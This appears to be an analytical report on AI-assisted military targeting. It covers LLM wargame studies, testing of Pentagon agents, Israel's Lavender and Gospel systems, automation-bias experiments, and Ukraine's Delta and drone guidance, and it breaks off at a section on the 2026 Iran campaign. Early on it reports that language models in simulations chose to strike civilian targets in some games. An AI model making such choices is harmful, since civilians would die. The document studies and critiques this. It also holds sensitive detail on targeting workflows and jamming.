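Staff officers are also supposed to reject unlawful drafts, and the published DASH figures don't measure that separately. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often off-the-shelf language models chose civilian targets. Each game simulated an air conflict among six invented countries, all played by the same model. A game lasted 14 turns, and each turn a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ran from diplomacy to strikes on airbases, power stations and hospitals. Each model played 30 games, ten in each of three regions.

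| Model | Games with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces. Attacking them can be lawful, depending partly on the expected harm. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty score based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The models' strikes became more harmful by this measure as the fighting went on, with the average score rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

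A game allowed up to 252 actions, and choosing at random from the menu would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. The models clearly avoided civilian targets most of the time, but they still chose to strike one in about a sixth of the games, which would be unacceptable from a staff officer.

Drinkall had no human players for comparison. The models also played governments, whereas a planning tool's drafts would go to a staff and its lawyers. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the rates predict how models adapted for military use would behave. The gap between models is more informative. Gemini made about a quarter as many civilian strikes as LLaMA, a difference too large to attribute to chance, while GPT-4o's count was not clearly different from either. A buyer who tested only for speed could unknowingly choose a model that makes more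 civilian strikes.

### Testing an agent

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that commanders will make every decision and that it will test the system rigorously. To examine what such testing could establish, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions that these practices rely on and that AI agents weaken.

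A planning agent takes many steps, each building on the last, so two staffs who give it the same problem can get different plans without either having made a mistake. This conflicts with testers' usual assumption that repeated trials sample a stable process. An agent that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently in March from how it did when it passed its test in January, even if nobody has updated it, so testers can't assume, as they usually do, that a result stays valid until someone changes the software. A plan that looks sound may also depend on a fuel table that the agent failed to open, and testers will miss this if they grade only the final answer.

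Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support a broad claim that such a system works, but that better methods could support narrower ones. A military could specify which missions an agent may plan, and build in limits that block certain actions regardless of the model's output. Such limits could enforce a ban on striking hospitals, as long as the database correctly lists them as hospitals. Testers could grade the agent's steps as well as its plan, and run the same problem many times to measure how much the results vary. If 20 runs send the bomber by the northern route 11 times and by the southern route nine times, the commander should know that another run could easily have produced a different route. Test results would also expire under stated conditions, and someone would take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty.

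These proposals are sensible but largely untried in military command, and Richard and colleagues ran no experiments. They also leave it to later work to determine whether a person can supervise an agent effectively, because that requires experiments on people as well as software. The Air Force's published DASH results don't answer this question either, although the Air Force relies on battle managers to notice when the software has sent an infrared missile into cloud.

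## Israel's target lists in Gaza and experiments on whether people check machine advice

The US Air Force's battle managers checked software in two-week trials where no lives depended on the answer, but Israeli intelligence officers used comparable software in a war. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began bombing Gaza. Its analysts used data systems including the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which points them to buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which does something similar for people. Most of what outsiders know about how these systems were used comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israel-based outlet, and its partner Local Call. The IDF says the central claims are false.

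### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, gave the best-known figure for the speedup in an interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. He said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but its new AI-based target unit produced 100 a day in the May 2021 war. Kochavi was comparing quiet periods with a war, so the 730-fold difference overstates the speedup. Israel struck 3,400 targets in 2008, which would have taken 68 years to prepare at 50 a year.

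The number of targets struck is a better guide. +972 Magazine collected the totals for five operations in Gaza:

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was about three times that of 2021, and the bombing lasted much longer. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Officers told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets with military value after ten days in 2021 and after three weeks in 2014.

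The Gospel may explain why that didn't happen again, but the army had also widened its definition of a target, which would have lengthened the list whatever software it used. The army classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. It had also begun to mark the homes of junior Hamas members, which one security official said it had not regularly done before.

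The IDF describes the Gospel as a tool that combines many datasets and suggests which structures an analyst should look into. It says the analyst then examines the sources behind the suggestion, and a second officer must approve the target. A member of the target unit described a less careful process to +972 Magazine, in which staff worked through a checklist with "no time to delve deep into the target" and superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

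### Lavender and the scoring of people

Six intelligence officers said in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the software relies on "positive unlabeled learning", which an Israeli officer described in a February 2023 talk about a very similar tool. Developers start with surveillance data on people the army already considers militants. The software finds what these people have in common, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them. Nobody has confirmed who in the rest of the population is a civilian, so the software has no reliable examples of civilians to learn from.

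The head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, wrote a book in 2021 about building such a machine. The clues he suggested included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. These may have been useful in peacetime, but within two months the war had displaced 1.7 million people inside Gaza, by the UN's count, so a new address was little evidence that someone was a militant.

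Officers set a threshold score, and anyone above it became a potential target. According to the six officers, an analyst then checked that the person was male, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The name went into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when the person seemed to have entered the family home. If the expected number of civilian deaths was within a limit, aircraft could bomb the house, usually at night. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but did not confirm any further details.

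Commanders authorized civilian deaths in advance, up to a limit. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the limit was 15 or 20 for each junior militant. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said it later fell to five for a while, "which made it really difficult for us to attack" when a whole family was at home.

Errors could also occur after a name was chosen. The man's phone could have passed to someone else, or he could have left the house between the alert and the strike. The number of civilians was uncertain too. Human Rights Watch describes a separate tool that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one. Israeli officers told journalists that this helped determine which weapons they could use there. But Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and residents whose phones had run out of battery would have appeared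 to have left.

### The 10% error rate

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

If one name in ten was wrong, that list included 3,700 people who did not belong to an armed group. The real number could easily have been higher. A sample of 300 names with 10% errors is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 14%. The error rate also depends on the threshold, which is a bigger problem than the sampling uncertainty. B. said officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that at times the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

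The 10% error rate seems too low for the longest list. If 90% of its 37,000 names were right, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300 militants, but the Israeli army estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, so both figures could be right, but only if the software missed hardly anyone. It seems more likely that the sample came from a shorter list with a higher threshold, or that the checkers counted people with looser ties to Hamas. One officer who worked with Lavender's developers said the training data labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives.

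Gaza had 2.3 million people, so a small change in the software's error rate greatly changes the number of wrong names. The software would produce 3,700 wrong names if it misjudged only about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants, and twice as many if it misjudged one in 300.

The check that a target was a man used information that the score may have lacked, since an analyst apparently listened to a voice on the phone. It would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife. B. said, however, that most of the errors arose when a man had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and all of these would pass. A person approved these targets, but nothing that person checked could have led to a refusal.

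### What Israel disputes

The IDF's fullest reply is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. Under IDF rules, a human analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules also prohibit using either system as the sole basis for a target.

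| Reported figure | Who reported it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day in 2021, against 50 a year at times before | Kochavi | The Gospel suggests where to look and doesn't select targets |
| 37,000 people marked | Officers, to +972 Magazine | No such kill list exists |
| About 20 seconds to review a name | B., to +972 Magazine | An analyst must examine each target independently |
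| About 10% of names wrong | Officers, to +972 Magazine | The tools reduce errors; it gives no rate |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, to +972 Magazine | It assesses every strike individually |

Much of this reply is about rules, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if the rules required an independent examination but officers under pressure skipped it for some weeks with their commanders' approval.

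Other parts of the reply are harder to reconcile with the army's earlier statements. In its response to the Guardian, the army denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in the 2023 talk, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and said that officers ranked the results and set a threshold. An IDF spokesperson also said in November 2023 that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

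The officers' accounts have problems too. The approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, but one of the six officers, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. On that timeline, much of the bombing happened before the 20-second checks became routine. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), their study of West Point cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite later reporting by the Washington Post. They judge that the early accounts of operators having only seconds were likely incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

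That correction affects who is responsible more than how great the danger is. If commanders accept a score of 80, for example, as sufficient, an analyst with an hour to review a name that scores 85 may still have no reason to reject it.

Outsiders can't settle the factual dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to a system built more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the system. Human Rights Watch's press release *Gaza* reports that the military did not answer the detailed questions the organisation sent in May 2024. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army told the Washington Post the tools had "minimized collateral damage". The October 2026 update repeats that the tools reduce errors, but gives no figures for either claim.

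### Time for each name

The review-capacity formula from the first section shows how a faster supply of targets affects checking. The calculations in this table use a staff of 20 reviewers, each working an eight-hour day. The staff size is invented because the IDF hasn't published the real number.

| Workload | Items per day | Time for each with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 70 minutes each |
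|---|---|---|---|
| Targets at the 2021 rate | 136 | 70 minutes | 20 |
| Targets at the 2023 rate | 429 | 22 minutes | 63 |
| 37,000 names in two weeks | 2,643 | Under 4 minutes | About 390 |

Twenty reviewers could have spent more than an hour on each target in 2021, but only 22 minutes in 2023 and less than four minutes on each name on the longest Lavender list. Restoring the 2021 review time for that list would have taken 390 reviewers. That may have been possible, since the IDF's target unit had hundreds of members, but they had other work and a thorough investigation of one person could take days. With a 20-second check, two reviewers could get through the day's 2,643 names.

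B. wasn't short of time for the check itself, judging by his own figures. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and did "dozens of them every day". Even 90 names would have taken half an hour. He may have spent the rest of his shift estimating civilian deaths or finding houses, but the check was apparently short because his superiors wanted no more from it. Another officer said the army didn't want to "invest manpower and time" in a junior militant.

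The officers say they knew about the errors and that the army had decided to accept them, so this isn't quite automation bias. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) worry more about a subtler effect. They argue that software that recommends targets lets people hand over the weightiest part of the decision, and that how it presents a recommendation can incline them to accept it even when the decision is formally theirs. Researchers can test whether people really defer in this way.

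### Nine thousand people and a drawing of an aeroplane

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these tests in 2022, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and reported it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's by looking at the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

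In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. People who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those with the most background. The group with the most background doesn't represent experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions about how AI works, and the measure of background gave more weight to having used AI or heard about it.

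Harder rounds also changed how far people relied on advice, but those rounds both hid more of the aircraft and added time pressure, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. The experiment's 7 or 10 seconds also can't be compared directly with B.'s 20. In the easier rounds, participants could see everything they needed to prove the adviser wrong, while an analyst who only listens for a man's voice doesn't have enough information to do that.

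### Soldiers-to-be against the public

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of ordinary adults, arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. In May 2025, they tested that assumption with Resnick Samotin by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

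| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
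| Kept their answer despite correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public group to adopt a wrong answer from the AI. They also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested, which the public group barely did, and hardly cared whether it was a machine or a person.

Skill could explain part of the gap. The public group scored little better than chance even in practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from something described as extensively tested. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Training may account for it, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. The study can't show this, however, because the academy selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and far more people began using AI in the three years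 between the two surveys.

The last row of the table does not show clearly how often either group rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. They say they counted only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But with AI advice in 44% of rounds, 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each would have received it in about 519 rounds in total, and the study counts 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. If cadets did as well as they had during practice, those rounds would make up about 38 of the 44 percentage points, compared with about 26 of the 45 for the public.

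### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on decisions closer to those in Gaza, which carry more moral weight than recognising a wing shape. Participants looked at ambiguous images, judged whether they showed enemy combatants or civilians, and decided whether to kill. A robot then gave its opinion. In the first experiment, whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference. In the second, participants trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike.

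The robot disagreed at random, so its objections contained no information about the target, but participants often reversed their decisions anyway. Such reversals lower accuracy when people's first judgments are right more often than wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time and gives way to every random objection will, on average, abandon seven correct answers for every three mistakes they correct.

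People can sound much more sceptical when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military ethical decisions, participants who had a robot adviser frequently doubted that it understood right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. That is weak reassurance, because people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it. A target list also looks like a factual claim about who somebody is rather than moral advice, and people seem more willing to defer on questions of fact.

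None of these tasks closely resembles combat. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Analysts in a war may check less carefully because they are tired, or more carefully because they fear killing a family, and the experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

The experiments also make errors unrealistically common. The adviser in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, whereas Lavender was reportedly wrong one time in ten, and people tend to stop looking for mistakes they seldom find. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. B. said officers in his unit checked carefully at first, then stopped once the system seemed to be "getting it right" most of the time.

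### A brief check or a tired staff

B. nevertheless defended the method. He told +972 Magazine that he and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical method far more than a soldier whose friend had just been killed. His argument is serious, because grieving, exhausted people with thousands of files to read would make many mistakes, and some might not try very hard to avoid them. If they got 15% of names wrong, software with a 10% error rate and a brief human check would be the safer choice for each name.

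Nobody has published the staff's error rate, so the 15% is only an illustration. The IDF could measure it by having three groups of analysts assess randomly chosen names. The first group would work without Lavender at wartime speed, the second would see Lavender's score and have 20 seconds per name, and the third would see the score and the full evidence. About 700 names per group would be enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from 15%, and the army has already checked several hundred names by hand once.

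Establishing who really was a militant would be the difficult part of the test. Another analyst's opinion isn't good enough if it is based on the same intercepted calls. A captured membership roll would be a better standard, and the IDF does collect enemy documents. The test would have to cover each threshold officers used. Records of how often and why reviewers rejected names would then show whether they behaved the same way in the war as in the test.

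Even a result that favoured the software would establish only the error rate per name. Suppose the tired staff could investigate 2,000 people in the time the software takes to mark 37,000. With a 15% error rate, the staff would wrongly mark 300 people. The software, with a 10% error rate, would wrongly mark 3,700, putting over twelve times as many innocent people on the list despite being more accurate. B.'s argument is strongest if the army would have bombed as many houses anyway, on worse information. That is possible, given the pressure he described, but the argument is then about a policy of bombing junior militants at home, which no accuracy test can justify.

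Another officer told +972 Magazine that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". If a 20-minute check caught half of the wrong names, checking a list of 100 names with ten errors would take about 33 hours and remove five wrongly listed people. That is less than seven hours of an analyst's time per person removed, without counting the families who lived in the same houses.

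## Ukraine: dispersed drone units and jammed radio links

At the front in Ukraine, the target may be a single soldier running along a line of trees who will reach cover within minutes, whereas a house in Gaza would still have been there after a 20-minute check. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes a "kill zone" miles wide, where drones fly around the clock and can sometimes hit whatever moves within seconds. Troops on both sides have spread out and stay hidden as much as they can, so targets are smaller and visible more briefly than they used to be.

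If such targets stay exposed for five minutes on average, then by the loop-time formula a 20-minute loop catches about 2% of them and a four-minute loop about 45%. Dispersal also makes the short loop harder to achieve, because drone crews and guns have to scatter and hide too. The unit that sees a target often isn't the one that can hit it.

### From a sighting to a shot

In 2014, a group of Ukrainian volunteers called Aerorozvidka began flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists. Each sighting reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. In response, the group developed Delta, which began as a shared digital map. The army largely kept to paper maps and radios until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The defence ministry took over Delta in 2023, and Janes reports that in August 2025 the minister ordered its use at every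 level of the armed forces.

At a command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, software drew coloured frames on live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where it was hard to tell them apart. A red frame marked a running Russian soldier. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which marked his position on the maps of all nearby units, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. After the first missed, the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units. Delta also keeps each target's history, so a crew can see whether others have already disabled a howitzer and which tactics failed against it.

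An American officer who watched Delta in use describes the US Army's usual process in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. A sensor reports upward, an intelligence section validates the report, a headquarters ranks it, another cell assigns a weapon, and the order travels back down. Each handoff takes time and can lose information. With Delta, the drone, the analyst and the weapon can belong to different units that all work from the same entry.

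Artillery crews also use Kropyva, tablet software that helps them plot targets and aim. It shares data with Delta, but CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* says the two are not fully integrated. When an observer submits a target, another program, GIS Arta, works out which of the available artillery units should fire, much as a taxi app picks a driver.

Several people have given figures for the time saved. A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps gave one to Méheut and Konovalova, and Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, gave another to Business Insider. Epstein (2025) and *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* both carry the Business Insider article, and Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* summarizes it. The figure for GIS Arta comes from *GrAI-assisted Artillery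 (GIS Arta)*, an entry in an anonymous online catalogue. Army Technology's *Just five minutes* quotes an unnamed observer of the war.

| What the figure covers | Before | After | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit's report to the first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | Khartiia officer, August 2026 |
| Detecting a target and passing on the data | Up to 72 hours | About 2 minutes | Myronenko, November 2025 |
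| An artillery fire mission with GIS Arta | 20 minutes | Under 1 minute | Anonymous catalogue |
| Tactical decision cycle in heavy fighting | No figure | 5 minutes | Unnamed observer |

The Khartiia officer's figure is the most useful because it covers a period with a clear start and finish. It amounts to a four- to sevenfold speedup in one battalion's experience. Myronenko's figure amounts to a speedup of over 2,000 times, but it compares the slowest cases before Delta with a typical case now, and a ministry has reasons to advertise its own software. The GIS Arta figure probably leaves out the shell's flight time, since a shell can take about a minute to travel 20 kilometres.

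Army Technology's observer said the five-minute cycle was standard for Russian forces too. Russia has no equivalent of Delta in general use, so if the observer is right, Delta can't fully explain the faster cycle. Part of the gain on both sides must come from having a drone overhead that can both watch and attack. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine's Drone War* describes decision loops compressed to machine speed, but that seems premature while an officer still has to type coordinates into a laptop.

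### Too much video

More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). The founder of OCHI, a system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint that OCHI alone added five or six terabytes a day. If an hour of video is two gigabytes, six terabytes is 3,000 hours, which would take 375 people an eight-hour shift to watch once. Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues (2026), in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a white paper from a NATO-linked air power centre, conclude that humans can no longer analyse battlefield sensor data in real time.

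Ukraine filters the video in stages. The Vezha program brings the live feeds together and can mark possible targets in them. It covers roughly 50,000 streams, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. Another program, Avengers, was built to recognise military equipment in thousands of feeds at once. Users can set Delta to alert them only when a certain kind of object appears in a certain area, so a crew guarding one road doesn't have to follow the rest of the front.

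According to CSIS's paper, in late 2024 Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, or some 52,000 a month, while military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month to Delta. These counts suggest that software accounted for less than a tenth of the entries, though its share has probably grown since.

Finding targets may no longer be the main limit on attacks. In Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025), the defence minister says Delta verified over 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets in two months, a quarter of them people. That is about 65,000 a month, or one for every nine objects that people were entering each month a year earlier. Many entries must be repeat sightings or things not worth a drone, but the gap suggests that crews have more targets than they can attack. If so, software that ranks targets well could help more than software that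 finds more of them.

### The last few hundred metres

Faster sharing of targets doesn't help if the drone loses contact with its pilot on the way in. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so if the pilot's transmitter and the jammer have equal power, the drone receives them in the ratio

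jammer / pilot = (D / d)²

where D is the drone's distance from the pilot and d its distance from the jammer. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target and the jammer is beside it. Halfway there, the two signals are equally strong. At 300 metres from the target, the jammer's signal is about 1,000 times stronger. Radios that hop between frequencies can hold out for longer, but the drone is still most likely to lose its link just before it hits. It also dives at that point, and hills or buildings may block what remains of the signal.

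At 30 metres a second, a drone covers the last 300 metres in ten seconds. A truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour moves 100 metres in that time. If nobody is steering the drone, it will miss the truck, and it could easily miss a parked one in a crosswind.

One solution is terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself at the end of its flight. Frontliner's *AI soldier* explains that while the link still works, the operator picks a target on a tablet and decides whether to attack. As the drone comes within range of the jammers, its software locks onto the target in the camera image. It then finds the same object in each new frame and corrects the drone's course, whether or not the operator is still connected. A person has chosen the target but, as with an artillery shell that has already been fired, can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up in the last ten seconds.

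Drone units can counter jamming without automation. PubAffairs Bruxelles, summarising a study by the French think tank Ifri (2026), lists a much simpler countermeasure, connecting the drone to its pilot by fibre-optic cable. This leaves no radio link to jam, and the pilot keeps control until impact. But carrying the cable limits the drone's range, and the cable can snag or break.

### How much terminal guidance helps

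Frontliner reports that computer vision raised the strike success rate of Ukraine's forces from 30% to 80%. The 80% more plausibly describes the drones that use computer vision. It can't be true of the forces as a whole, because *Ukranian Drones*, a press report, finds that drones under full human control remain far more common than semi-autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones with autonomous navigation often need only one or two attempts per target, compared with eight or nine without it. Success rates of 30% without guidance and 80% with it would mean an average of 3.3 and 1.25 drones per hit, so the two sources roughly agree about drones with guidance but not about those without it. Eight or nine drones per hit implies a success rate of about 12%, which may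 reflect heavier jamming or less experienced pilots. Neither source's figures come from a controlled comparison, and crews may save their better drones for easier or more valuable targets. The improvement is probably real and large, but its size is uncertain.

Guidance also saves time. The simple loop formula leaves this out because it assumes that the first shot hits. If each attempt takes five minutes and crews attack with one drone at a time, 3.3 attempts without guidance take about 17 minutes, and 1.25 attempts with it take about six. That difference of about ten minutes is not far short of the 15 to 17 minutes that the Khartiia officer reported. Crews can also save time without guidance by launching several drones at once, as they did against the running soldier. If each drone has a 30% chance of hitting and failures are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three drones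 hits. But the failures may not be independent, because a single jammer can stop all three.

### Who picks the target

The success rates count hits on whatever the operator or the software selected, even if it was the wrong target, so a drone that chooses its own target raises the separate problem of whether it chooses correctly. The technology for this partly exists. Frontliner reports that the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone, can distinguish 64 types of Russian equipment. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has trained software to search for and identify a stationary target. But *Ukranian Drones* found no publicly known drone in the war that automated every step of a combat mission, and Ifri concluded that AI had mainly assisted people.

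Russia may have gone further in 2026 by using drones that select their own targets. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer with readable object-recognition code in the drone's wreckage. Such code would show what the drone could look for, but wouldn't by itself rule out that an operator picked the target. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Russia's autonomous long-range weapons), a November 2026 study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets.

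Jamming near the target is a good reason to use terminal guidance, but a much weaker reason to let the weapon choose its target, since a person can decide during the approach if the link fails only ten seconds before impact. When the link fails an hour before impact, nobody can check what the drone has found. That hardly matters for a refinery or an airfield, because planners can pick the target in advance and the drone only has to find its way there. Russia's Geran drones now navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, according to a Ukrainian adviser quoted in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). American Tomahawk missiles used a similar method in the 1980s. The pressure to automate the choice of target is greatest for moving targets far behind the front. A commander would have to authorize a type of target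 and an area in advance, much as Patriot crews do when they switch on automatic fire.

CSIS reports that the ministry's Avengers system can find equipment hidden under camouflage or in forests and can tell decoys from real targets. Camouflage is still a reason to doubt how well the system works, because CSIS gives no error rates and the count of 12,000 detections a week doesn't include the vehicles Avengers missed.

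If camouflage often causes the software to miss targets, that is mainly a reason for people to search the video too, because a missed howitzer is a lost opportunity. The case for having a person approve each strike depends more on false identifications, such as mistaking a tractor for a howitzer or a Ukrainian vehicle for a Russian one. The orange frames at the command post marked those doubtful cases, and an officer was there to look at them.

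Ukrainian developers give practical reasons to expect such mistakes. One who builds drones for the National Guard and goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that good labels matter far more than a good model, and that cleaning and labelling the data was the hard part. Another, "Jack", said that tracking needed separate training for thermal cameras at night and ordinary cameras in daylight. A recogniser that does well on a summer afternoon could therefore do badly on a winter night. A person watching might notice the error. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told UNITED24 Media that systems should be able to justify the actions they propose, which assumes that someone will weigh the justification. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) thought an American strike that year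 showed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

### A shared map against a central platform

Delta started as a single map that soldiers wanted, while the Pentagon's CJADC2 started with a plan to connect everything. Delta's developers added programs as needs arose. One of these, Mission Control, looks like a spreadsheet and lets drone crews book times and areas so that they don't jam each other. By late 2024, crews were using it to plan about 106,000 missions a month. In May 2026, US Army secretary Daniel Driscoll told the Senate that Delta, unlike the US system, connected every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network.

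In Hedgehog, a 2025 exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 participants, NATO troops faced a Ukrainian-led team of about ten that used Delta. The team mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in half a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *NATO Drills Reveal Drone Warfare Could Eliminate Two Battalions in a Day*. But one participant recalled the NATO battle group "just walking around" and parking its vehicles without any disguise. Troops who did that in Ukraine wouldn't last long even against an enemy with slower software, so the result reflects the battle group's training at least as much as it reflects Delta.

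Delta is also less decentralized than it looks, because the ministry runs it, its servers are abroad, and units at the front mostly reach them through Starlink, an American company's satellite service. But those units now decide who attacks. The Maven Smart System, by contrast, shortens the work of a headquarters, which then sends requests up a chain of command. Letting units at the front decide avoids that wait, but a wrong marker can reach every crew in the area before anyone senior has seen it.

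Much of Delta's speed depends on the weapons it directs. A small attack drone carries its own explosive, needs no tanker or escort, and is cheap enough for a crew to launch on a doubtful sighting. Launching one doesn't require most of the checks and bookings in the American air tasking cycle, which a bomber would still need even if its planners used Delta. Ukraine's long-range attacks, such as the one in May 2024 on a refinery about 900 miles away, also need much more planning than a strike on a nearby tree line.

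In Ukraine, Tsvok's team has built SPECTR, a chatbot that answers questions using Delta and other systems, and commanders are due to test it for planning attacks. Tsvok predicts in Reuters' *Ukraine's Defense AI Chief Predicts 'New Paradigm' of Warfare* that such tools will merge into one network overseeing the whole battlefield within three to five years if the war continues.

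## The 2026 air campaign against Iran and the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces mostly attacked places they had known about for years, whereas Ukrainian drone crews usually attack targets that came into view minutes earlier. Pentagon planners used the Maven Smart System far more heavily in this campaign, Operation Epic Fury, than they had before, and officials partly credited it for the campaign's pace. On the first morning, a missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 120 children.

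### A thousand targets in a day

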